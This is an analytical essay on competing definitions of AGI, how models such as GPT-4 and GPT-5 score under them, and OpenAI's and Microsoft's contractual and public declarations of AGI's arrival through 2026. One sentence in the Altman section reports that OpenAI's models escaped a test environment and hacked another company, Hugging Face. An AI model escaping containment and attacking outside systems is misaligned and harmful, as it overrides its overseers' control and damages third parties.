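"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" describes GPT-4 as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. Its working definition of intelligence, from a 1994 statement by a group of psychologists, includes planning and learning from experience. The paper calls GPT-4 incomplete because it planned poorly and could not learn from experience once trained.

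The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought it silly to call GPT-4 an early, incomplete AGI. In *The Sparks of AGI?*, he asked whether a calculator or Siri might also be one. The comparison with a calculator is unfair, since a calculator does one thing and GPT-4 did hundreds, but his question exposes a real weakness. The team never specified how incomplete a system could be and still count, so it is hard to see what result would have refuted its claim.

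Marcus made a more serious complaint about method, which was that OpenAI had disclosed neither the model's architecture nor its training data, so readers couldn't check whether the training data included similar tasks. They also couldn't repeat the tests, because the public received a later version that OpenAI had trained further for safety. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged that their approach was subjective and informal. Their examples are good evidence that GPT-4 could do some surprising things, but readers can learn little from them about how often it could do so.

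### Google DeepMind's grid

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (November 2023), Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a grid. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones, and the other grades how well they perform compared with people.

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None |
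| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4, Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human |

To count as general, a system has to reach the standard on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a Virtuoso but narrow. The copy of the grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Gemini, and Meta's Llama 2 as "Emerging AGI". ChatGPT's paying customers were already using GPT-4, so the rating effectively applied to GPT-4 too.

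The Decoder's news report *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google Deepmind* was accurate, but its headline could easily mislead people because a system can be an "Emerging AGI" without matching skilled people at anything. AGI in the broad sense corresponds to at least Level 2, and Morris and colleagues thought no public system had reached that. Marcus and the Microsoft team could both accept Level 1 and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

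Under the grid, AGI would also have five arrival dates, one for each level. A historian could identify the first Emerging AGI and the first Competent AGI without deciding which was the "real" one.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid treats generality as all or nothing, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). They instead propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. With only two categories, even a system that gains one task at a time must jump from narrow to general in a single step.

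A harder problem is that nobody had the measurements the percentiles require. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), acknowledges that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. The 2023 placements were informed judgements and can't show how far GPT-4 was from Level 2.

### A score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The 33 authors include Marcus and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They took their list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by analysing over a century of results from human ability tests, and adapted the tests for machines. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 counts as an AGI.

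The last column of this table is an alternative set of weights, invented for someone who mainly wants help with written office work.

| Ability | GPT-4 (out of 10) | GPT-5 (out of 10) | Office weight (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 20 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 15 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 5 |
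| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total, equal weights** | **27** | **57** | |
| **Total, office weights** | **38.5** | **74** | |

GPT-4 lost 40 points by scoring zero in four areas, two of which were sight and hearing. The zero for sight applies to the product as launched in ChatGPT, which took only text. OpenAI's technical report described GPT-4 as accepting images as well, and users later got that feature. Sight and hearing account for 10 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, so a third of the measured progress came from abilities for which GPT-4 had received no credit.

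The zero for reasoning is more surprising because it includes theory of mind, which the Microsoft team had rated as very advanced, along with deduction, induction, planning and adapting to feedback. The two teams used different questions and possibly different versions of the model. Hendrycks and colleagues also award whole points for reaching an adult standard, so a model with some ability can still score zero. Still, such different ratings of the same skill suggest that the choice of test matters as much as the definition.

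The zero for storing memories is the hardest to dispute, because GPT-4 learned nothing lasting from its conversations after training. Users had to repeat any information it needed in each new conversation.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to favour breadth, and that other weights could be reasonable. The office weights raise GPT-4's score from 27 to 38.5. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory has 16 broad abilities, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the definition leaves out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. If those six counted equally and GPT-4 scored zero on all of them, its total would fall from 27 to about 17.

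However, no set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 scores at least as high on every ability. No weights can make GPT-4 an AGI either, because its total can't exceed 80 even if only general knowledge, its best ability, counts. GPT-5 could reach 100, but only if reading, writing and mathematics were all that counted.

### How much one missing ability should count

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that averaging lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. A person with no long-term memory can't compensate by knowing more history. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages,

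A(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ability scores on a scale of 0 to 100. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak abilities count for more. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, for which one multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root.

Fourati scores GPT-4 at 27 when p = 1, 16 when p = ½ and 0 when p = 0. His preferred measure, the average of A(p) over p from −1 to 1, gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24.

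Fourati argues convincingly that high scores in some abilities shouldn't freely make up for low scores in others, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this argument. They warn that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. Fourati's numbers are less convincing. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 depends on that number and would be half as large if the number were a thousand times smaller. He also notes that his scores are close to the models' results on some hard reasoning benchmarks, but the scales have no common unit, so a 24 on one can't be compared directly with an 18 on another.

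Researchers who agree on every test result could also disagree about whether capability had jumped, because they average the scores differently. Suppose GPT-5's successor differed from it only in scoring 3 out of 10 for storing memories, instead of 0. The ordinary average would rise from 57 to 60, while the geometric mean, with zeros counted as zeros, would rise from 0 to 54.

### The case that AGI is already here

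GPT-4 is nowhere near AGI by the strictest of these measures. In their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, the computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that such measures test for the wrong thing, and they emphasized the word "general". Earlier systems did only the tasks their designers had trained them for. The language models of 2023 could take on almost any topic or task, work in dozens of languages, handle images as well as text, and follow instructions for tasks nobody had foreseen. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig named ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude, and predicted that people would look back on these models as "the first true examples of AGI", just as they now see ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

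They accept that the models made simple arithmetic mistakes and invented citations. ENIAC was slow and unreliable too, and later computers were better machines of the same kind. In their view, fixing every flaw would mean building a superintelligence.

In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) called Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay "an epic act of goal-post shifting". The term's history partly supports him. The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig instead use the everyday meanings of "general" and "intelligence", and a model can be general in that sense while doing most things worse than a professional.

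The comparison with ENIAC also has a weak point. ENIAC was Turing-complete, so its slowness did not limit which calculations it could do in principle. Nothing similar was known to be true of GPT-4. Writing out the steps helped GPT-4 with sums, but extra time did not enable it to remember last week's conversation. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts that Alan Turing would have extended his idea of a universal computer to intelligence.

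The essay also describes a "meaningful discontinuity" between narrow and general systems, but cites Schaeffer and colleagues' work on scoring to argue that general intelligence is continuous. Both claims can be true if generality depends on how a system works and competence varies by degree. In that case, the argument dates the arrival of generality but leaves open when general systems became good enough to count as AGI.

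In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego made the case again, this time for newer models. They argued in a comment in *Nature* that AI systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They say people judge one another's intelligence from behaviour and should judge machines the same way. They concede that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", but people can recognise clear cases without one, as when they judge that a human is generally intelligent and a pocket calculator isn't.

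The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives the best of the replies that Daily Nous published. A big enough table of stored answers could in principle pass any typed test, but nobody would call the table intelligent. Whether good behaviour is evidence of intelligence depends on what we know about its source. Maudlin therefore thinks it is reasonable, not prejudiced, to draw different conclusions from the same answers depending on whether a person or a computer gives them.

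Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would call Maudlin's objection a demand about how a system is built, and say that if a test isn't enough, it should be replaced by a better one. Yet they make a similar inference when they discount a model's exam results because its developers tuned it to the exam. Maudlin's objection is strong against the claim that these systems have minds like ours, but weaker against a definition of AGI based only on what a system can do, such as Google DeepMind's.

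Daniel Story, another commenter, found that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent in defining general intelligence by what humans can do while dismissing the demand for a body as human-centred bias, since humans can control a body. They could fix this by limiting the definition to non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues did. Will Conner challenged them on agency. They accept that present models don't form their own goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Conner thinks that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations, and that Chen and colleagues assert the opposite without much argument.

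The *Nature* comment is about the models of 2026, so its conclusion does not automatically apply to GPT-4. GPT-4 stored no memories and planned badly, so it did not do "almost all" the cognitive tasks a human can. But if conversation is enough to credit a stranger with general intelligence, GPT-4 would often have qualified too. Chen and colleagues decline to set a threshold, which leaves GPT-4's status unclear and lets them say AGI has arrived without saying when.

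### Which of GPT-4's failures lasted

Many of GPT-4's failures quickly disappeared in later models. If they had persisted, they might have shown that language models were a dead end. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) found that the released model could not reliably add or multiply, and called it naive to expect general language models to plan with any success. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics, including geometry and calculus, on which GPT-4 had scored nothing. They also gave it full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, though planning was worth only one point and was tested with tasks such as fitting three cities and a meeting with a friend into a 14-day trip.

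Marcus's own lists had become outdated in the same way. The LessWrong post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* reports that in January 2020 he published problems that GPT-2 got wrong, and GPT-3 could solve most of them. He then listed 15 problems for GPT-3, and GPT-4 solved most of those. Such lists are useful records of what a model couldn't do, but poor guides to what its successors can't do. Solving the problems on a critic's list does not make a system an AGI either.

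Planning improved less evenly than one travel puzzle suggests. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on sliding-tile puzzles without tools such as a code interpreter. In the final experiment, a separate program supplied the legal moves at each step, but no model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking tended to get stuck in loops. In 68 per cent of its attempts, the smaller GPT-5-mini kept making legal moves until it reached the 50-move limit.

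*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. One model was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but models began to fail with eight disks, which take 255. Counting any wrong move as failure could explain much of this. A player with a 99 per cent chance of getting each move right has a 73 per cent chance of completing 31 moves without error, but only an 8 per cent chance of completing 255. Strict scoring can't explain everything, because the model that did well with five disks failed a river-crossing puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

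Both puzzle studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. Public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on the software tasks that METR used in November 2026, and those tasks would be hard to finish without some ability to plan. This is indirect evidence, since a model may plan well when writing software but badly when sliding tiles.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for storing memories and zero for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The memory score, though, depends on whether one is testing the model or the product. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes*, free users got a feature in June 2025 that lets ChatGPT refer back to earlier conversations, and ChatGPT began managing saved memories automatically that October. A user who asks for last week's shopping list may well get it. Hendrycks and colleagues regard looking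 things up in stored text as a workaround, because the model itself has learned nothing, but an employer who wants an assistant that remembers instructions might not care.

### The retirement of GPT-4

OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 30 April 2025, a little over two years after GPT-4's release. The release notes announcing the change called GPT-4 "a pivotal moment in ChatGPT's evolution". Software developers kept access for longer. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the original March 2023 version shut down on 26 March 2026 and that the remaining versions would follow on 23 October, the same date as o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model. By 18 November, OpenAI no longer listed GPT-4 among its upcoming shutdowns.

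GPT-4's retirement makes some of these disputes harder to settle. The Microsoft team's version was never public, and the public versions are no longer available. If researchers design a better test of theory of mind, only OpenAI, or someone it gives access to, can find out whether GPT-4 would have passed.

### Which model came first

People who think the line leading to AGI began with a language model disagree about which one. The writer Robin Sloan starts it with GPT-3, released in 2020, according to hpc.social's *Robin Sloan- AGI is already here!* Much like Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, he argues that language models turned out to serve any purpose, whereas earlier landmark systems each served only one. Willison (2026) quotes him as adding, "When exactly it arrived, we'll never know".

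If generality is the criterion, GPT-3 has a better claim than GPT-4 to being the first AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig emphasize in-context learning, in which a model picks up a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt. GPT-3 became known for this three years before their essay, and GPT-2 could do some of it in 2019, though badly. Their argument therefore implies that AGI arrived before the generation of models they chose, unless they also require a level of competence, which they don't specify.

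ChatGPT, which Altman picked in 2023, is the best candidate for a moment that the public noticed, but it is a better marker of the start of mass use than of general intelligence.

The reasoning models, which began with o1-preview in September 2024, have the strongest claim to being a turning point if the test is working through a problem. They addressed the weakness that the Microsoft team had recorded in GPT-4, and they arrived about nine months ahead of the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 a reasoning score of 0 and GPT-5 a score of 7, but they did not publish a score for o1, so the rise can't be attributed to it. In April 2025, OpenAI called o3, a later model in the series, a "step change". But companies often announce turning points, and this announcement came six days after the one that called GPT-4 pivotal.

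GPT-4 was not the first system to meet any of these criteria. The case for calling it the first AGI is that no earlier model was capable enough across enough tasks for a serious research team to argue in print that it was an AGI, if an incomplete one. GPT-4 therefore marks the start of that debate, which is easier to date than the arrival of AGI. Altman's more modest description, "a very early AI", fits the evidence better because it does not require GPT-4 to have met a particular threshold.

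Later developments could still change which model people remember. If the systems that eventually meet a strict definition of AGI get most of their ability from reinforcement learning, historians may trace them back to o1. If those systems depend on a new way of storing memories, the whole GPT series may look like a preliminary stage, and the lineage may start with a system that has attracted little attention so far.

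## Attempts to declare that AGI has arrived

For nearly seven years, OpenAI's commercial relationship with Microsoft depended on when AGI would arrive. The companies removed that condition in April 2026, and about four months later OpenAI's president told reporters he thought AGI was here. Declarations like his are weak evidence of what AI can do, since the speakers sell it, but they are better evidence of whether people can recognise AGI when it arrives and whether its arrival shocks anyone.

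### The clause that gave AGI a legal date

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) said it would cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The deal did not include AGI itself. Greg Brockman, who wrote the post, described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. He also wrote that every year since 2012 had brought "a new step function advance in AI capabilities", from computer vision in 2012 to writing text in 2019. This is hard to reconcile with Altman's description of progress as a continual exponential, although one step a year, each in a different field, might look smooth over a longer period.

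The announcement left open who would decide that AGI had arrived. By 2023 OpenAI had given that decision to its board. VentureBeat reported that the six directors would determine when the company had "attained AGI", and that Microsoft's licences would not cover the resulting system. The six included Altman, Brockman and the policy researcher Helen Toner.

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information on an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect a profitable year until 2029.

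A sum of money is more exact than the word "AGI", but the contract required only that the systems be able to earn it, so somebody would have had to judge that ability before the money came in. The test also depended as much on market conditions as on the systems' capabilities. If a rival had halved its prices, AGI under this contract might have been delayed by years without any change in what OpenAI's models could do.

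OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI, and Microsoft from a late one. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Microsoft was worried about a premature declaration. On 28 October, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would now verify any declaration by OpenAI. Once the panel agreed, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI.

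The expert panel could have stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, but it could not have acted on an AGI that OpenAI chose not to declare. The legal date of AGI's arrival would also have been the date of the panel's decision, perhaps months after the system's release. OpenAI named neither the experts nor the test they would apply.

This arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced new terms, which Microsoft published in the same words. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Neither company mentioned AGI in the announcement. Willison concluded that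 the clause no longer applied, and Brockman confirmed this in September, telling reporters that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

Two companies with billions of dollars at stake had replaced a clause that depended on the arrival of AGI with fixed dates. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests the old clause was unworkable partly because the charter's wording was vague, and partly because it may be impossible to measure how well a system does real work before anyone deploys it. The clause's history is good evidence that "AGI" has no sharp boundary, but it doesn't show that nobody could write a workable test. The companies said they wanted certainty, and a date is more certain than any test, so they might have chosen dates even if a workable test existed.

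### Altman's changing verdicts

In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Some fans read teasers from OpenAI's employees as a sign that the company had already built AGI. Altman told them to cut their expectations a hundredfold, according to Fortune (2025), and OpenAI said it had not built AGI.

That June he published an essay, "The Gentle Singularity", which begins: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He went on to say that exponential progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but is really "one smooth curve". He had made the same argument in 2023, but without a point of no return. The metaphor suits the idea well, because a traveller falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special at the event horizon but could never come back. It is much less useful as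 a claim about AI, because Altman didn't say what anyone would observe if the horizon were still ahead.

In October he identified another beginning, telling Conversations with Tyler that GPT-5 was the first moment with a glimmer of AI doing new science. He said GPT-6 might bring a leap in science like the one in conversation from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He evidently doesn't think smooth progress rules out an identifiable first moment for each ability.

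His best-known remark on the subject, that AGI went "whooshing by", began as a forecast. In 2024, Windows Central reported, he predicted that in five years people would be saying "the AGI moment came and went". He compared this to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He said that five years earlier people would have denied that computers were going to pass it, and that society hardly changed when they did.

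By December 2025, Sam Altman was speaking of AGI in the past tense. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes him proposing that everyone agree that "AGI kinda went whooshing by". He said it hadn't changed the world that much yet, "but okay, fine, we built AGIs", and called the present a "fuzzy period" in which people disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. But in March 2024 he had told Lex Fridman that AGI implied a major change in the world, and these systems did not meet that standard.

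The expert-panel agreement was in force when Altman said this, so a formal declaration would have started the verification process. The joint statement in February suggests that neither company treated his podcast remark as a formal declaration. Altman had other reasons to move the conversation on, including that a company raising money on OpenAI's scale needs a goal it has not yet reached. Kantrowitz (2025), who interviewed him for *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*, describes a company in "Code Red" over Google's Gemini 3 model and facing questions about how it would pay for more than $1 trillion of infrastructure.

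Altman offered superintelligence as the goal. His candidate definition was a system that could do a better job than any person, even one with AI's help, as US president, head of a major company or head of a very large laboratory. Outperforming a person who has AI's help is a stricter condition than it looks. If that person can consult the same system and follow its advice, the system does better alone only when the person's own judgement makes the result worse. This is a real threshold, but testing it would mean putting an AI in charge of something important.

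Altman's statements became harder to reconcile in 2026. According to 龙's Chinese news report *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he said on a podcast that AGI was "very close" and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold. He had already said that OpenAI had built AGIs, at a time when it had released only earlier models.

On another podcast, released on 25 July, Altman said: "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defines the singularity as a threshold at which AI can improve itself. METR's findings at Anthropic that autumn support only a weak version of Altman's claim, since AI was speeding up research there but still depended on people. Shortly before the podcast, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Altman called the singularity "hugely positive" and said that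 some other companies' visions of the future were "quite terrifying".

In August he told TIME that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system that he would call AGI. If such a system stayed inside the company, only the staff would know when it arrived. Around the start of September, he called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and said he was inclined to call it an "irrelevant marketing term", according to the personal blog post *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026). Each of these statements is defensible under some definition of AGI, but no single definition makes them all true.

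### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Brockman ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". He had been more cautious earlier in the briefing. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Asked whether Astra could mark its arrival, he said, "I think it might be about this model." Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, relays a Washington Post version in which he left readers to decide for themselves, then added, "I think we're there." When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

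Journalists then had to choose a definition of AGI for Brockman. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the one in OpenAI's charter. Constantin used OpenAI's looser phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans". Their readers could reasonably have formed different ideas of what Brockman thought had happened.

His words had no legal effect, but a formal declaration would have mattered under the earlier agreements.

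| Terms in force | What declaring Astra an AGI could have done |
|---|---|
| 2023 | If the board agreed and Astra met the profit test, Microsoft's licences would not have covered it |
| October 2025 | If the experts agreed, OpenAI's revenue sharing and Microsoft's exclusive rights would have ended |
| April 2026 | Nothing |

OpenAI no longer stood to gain Microsoft's share of its revenue by declaring AGI, so it had one less motive to make a false claim. But it also no longer had to defend the claim to experts, which makes the declaration less credible.

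OpenAI still had a product to sell. When it restructured in October 2025, current and former employees and investors other than Microsoft held 47 per cent of the company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation held 26 per cent, and will receive significantly more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. All of them benefit if customers and investors believe Astra is AGI.

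Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, had argued that definitions of AGI mainly suit the economic arrangements of those trying to build it. The clause fits their argument well. AGI was defined as a sum of profit while early investors were waiting for their returns, left to outside experts to judge once Microsoft wanted protection, and described as a spiritual concept when no money depended on it. But a claim about AGI can be right even if the speaker has a motive for making it, so the model's performance is better evidence than the speaker's motive.

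Astra's performance gives Brockman's claim limited support. Its ECI score was close to the earlier trend, so that index shows no large jump at the moment he announced. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees in Hong's test, though one employer's tasks are a small sample. Nothing OpenAI showed at the launch comes close to the charter's definition, which includes physical work. Astra could lay out a circuit board, fill in a draft tax return and help improve a result about prime numbers. Brockman has a reasonable case under a definition that requires only broad competence at intellectual tasks.

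He also suggested that people might later see Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. Siegler noticed that both he and Altman were already trying to describe the launch in hindsight, and doubted that AI would have any single moment when everything changed. Whether Astra began an era depends on its successors, as Danto's argument about beginnings implies. Altman's 2023 remark about GPT-4 also predicted how a model would later be seen, but he predicted that his own new product would look primitive. That is more believable than a launch-day prediction that people will see the product as historic.

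Most people could not have judged for themselves that day, because OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and paying ChatGPT customers had to wait. Siegler expected nothing to change overnight and complained that his computer still couldn't arrange to get his mother home from the airport. ABC News had already reported in July that companies in industries from technology to airlines were cutting thousands of jobs and attributing the cuts to AI. Those cuts were spread over months and began before Astra's release. This fits the view that AGI could arrive without people feeling a shock, but a columnist's impressions are weak evidence of what the public felt. A survey that asked people the same questions before and after a release would be much better evidence.

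### The case that AGI is not a milestone

In "AGI is not a milestone" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a company's declaration of AGI, on whatever definition, gives nobody a reason to act differently. They contrast AGI with nuclear weapons. Witnesses to the first atomic explosion could see that the bomb worked, and its military consequences followed within weeks. AI's economic effects depend on firms redesigning products and jobs around it, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. If AGI is defined by its economic effects, people could therefore confirm it only long after someone had built it.

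When they wrote this, the Microsoft clause was an exception, since one of the world's largest companies could have lost valuable rights if AGI were declared. But a declaration had that effect only because two companies had agreed to it, and they later changed their minds. AI research is a more serious problem for the argument. A laboratory can use a new model in its research as soon as training ends, so a threshold in ability could have large effects there well before the rest of the economy adapted.

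Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, thinks such sudden changes are possible but that "AGI" is the wrong word for them. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, when AI systems did single jobs such as reading postcodes or detecting credit card fraud, every definition of AGI was so far from being met that people could discuss it without choosing one. If AI had then advanced evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because its abilities are so uneven, today's systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others. Toner notes that serious people announced AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

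She recommends that anyone predicting a sudden change name the development that would cause it. It could be fully automated AI research, which might set off an intelligence explosion; AI as adaptable as people, which might cause permanent mass unemployment; AI that no longer needs people to supply it with energy and chips; or conscious AI. These developments could arrive years apart, and each might have its own date. She objects to giving them all one name, which leaves open whether any of them will arrive suddenly.

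Her substitutes are better than "AGI", but some are also vague. For example, nobody has specified how quickly a system must learn an unfamiliar job to be as adaptable as a person. For AI far beyond today's, she suggests "superintelligence", which is equally vague but still useful because such AI is distant enough. One reader replied that misleading definitions of that word were already appearing. Given Altman's test involving the presidency, it may soon cause the same arguments as "AGI".

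Toner, Altman and Brockman once held three of the six votes that would have decided whether OpenAI had attained AGI. In 2026 Brockman said that it probably had, Altman said that it was close and then that the term was irrelevant, and Toner wanted people to stop using the word. All three were well-informed insiders who had worked from the same charter, so their disagreement is stronger evidence that AGI's arrival is hard to recognize than disagreement among strangers would be. However, much of the dispute is about the word rather than what the models can do.

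### Who still needs a date

Parties to a contract, regulators and forecasters need a condition that somebody can check on a particular day. They can often avoid the word "AGI". The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Compute is only loosely related to ability, but a company can count it. Pachocki's proposed limits on loss would work similarly.

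OpenAI used such a threshold for Astra. Its safety framework has a "critical" level for cybersecurity, which Fried describes as the level at which a model can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. When OpenAI determined that Astra could reach this level, it slowed the release to add safety tests, and it later restricted the most powerful abilities to a small group of trusted testers. This threshold also has borderline cases, but crossing it changed what the company did, while declaring the AGI era had no comparable effect.

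Forecasters who want to bet on AGI have to define it in the same practical spirit. A long-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". A single system has to meet four conditions:

- It reliably passes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it and can send text, images and audio.
- With suitable robotic hardware, it assembles a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions written for people.
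- It averages at least 90 per cent on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, and scores at least 75 per cent on every subject.
- It solves at least 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on its first attempt.

The question was still open in mid-2025. GPT-4 had come close to meeting one of its requirements two years earlier, with an average of 86.4 per cent on MMLU. A system must meet all four conditions, so the date depends on the hardest one, just as it depends on the strictest definition in the example of the three abilities. A system that could do every office job would still fail if it couldn't build the car. An AGI that a laboratory kept secret would not count, and neither would an announcement like Brockman's without the tests. The question has a clear answer mainly because its conditions were chosen somewhat arbitrarily.
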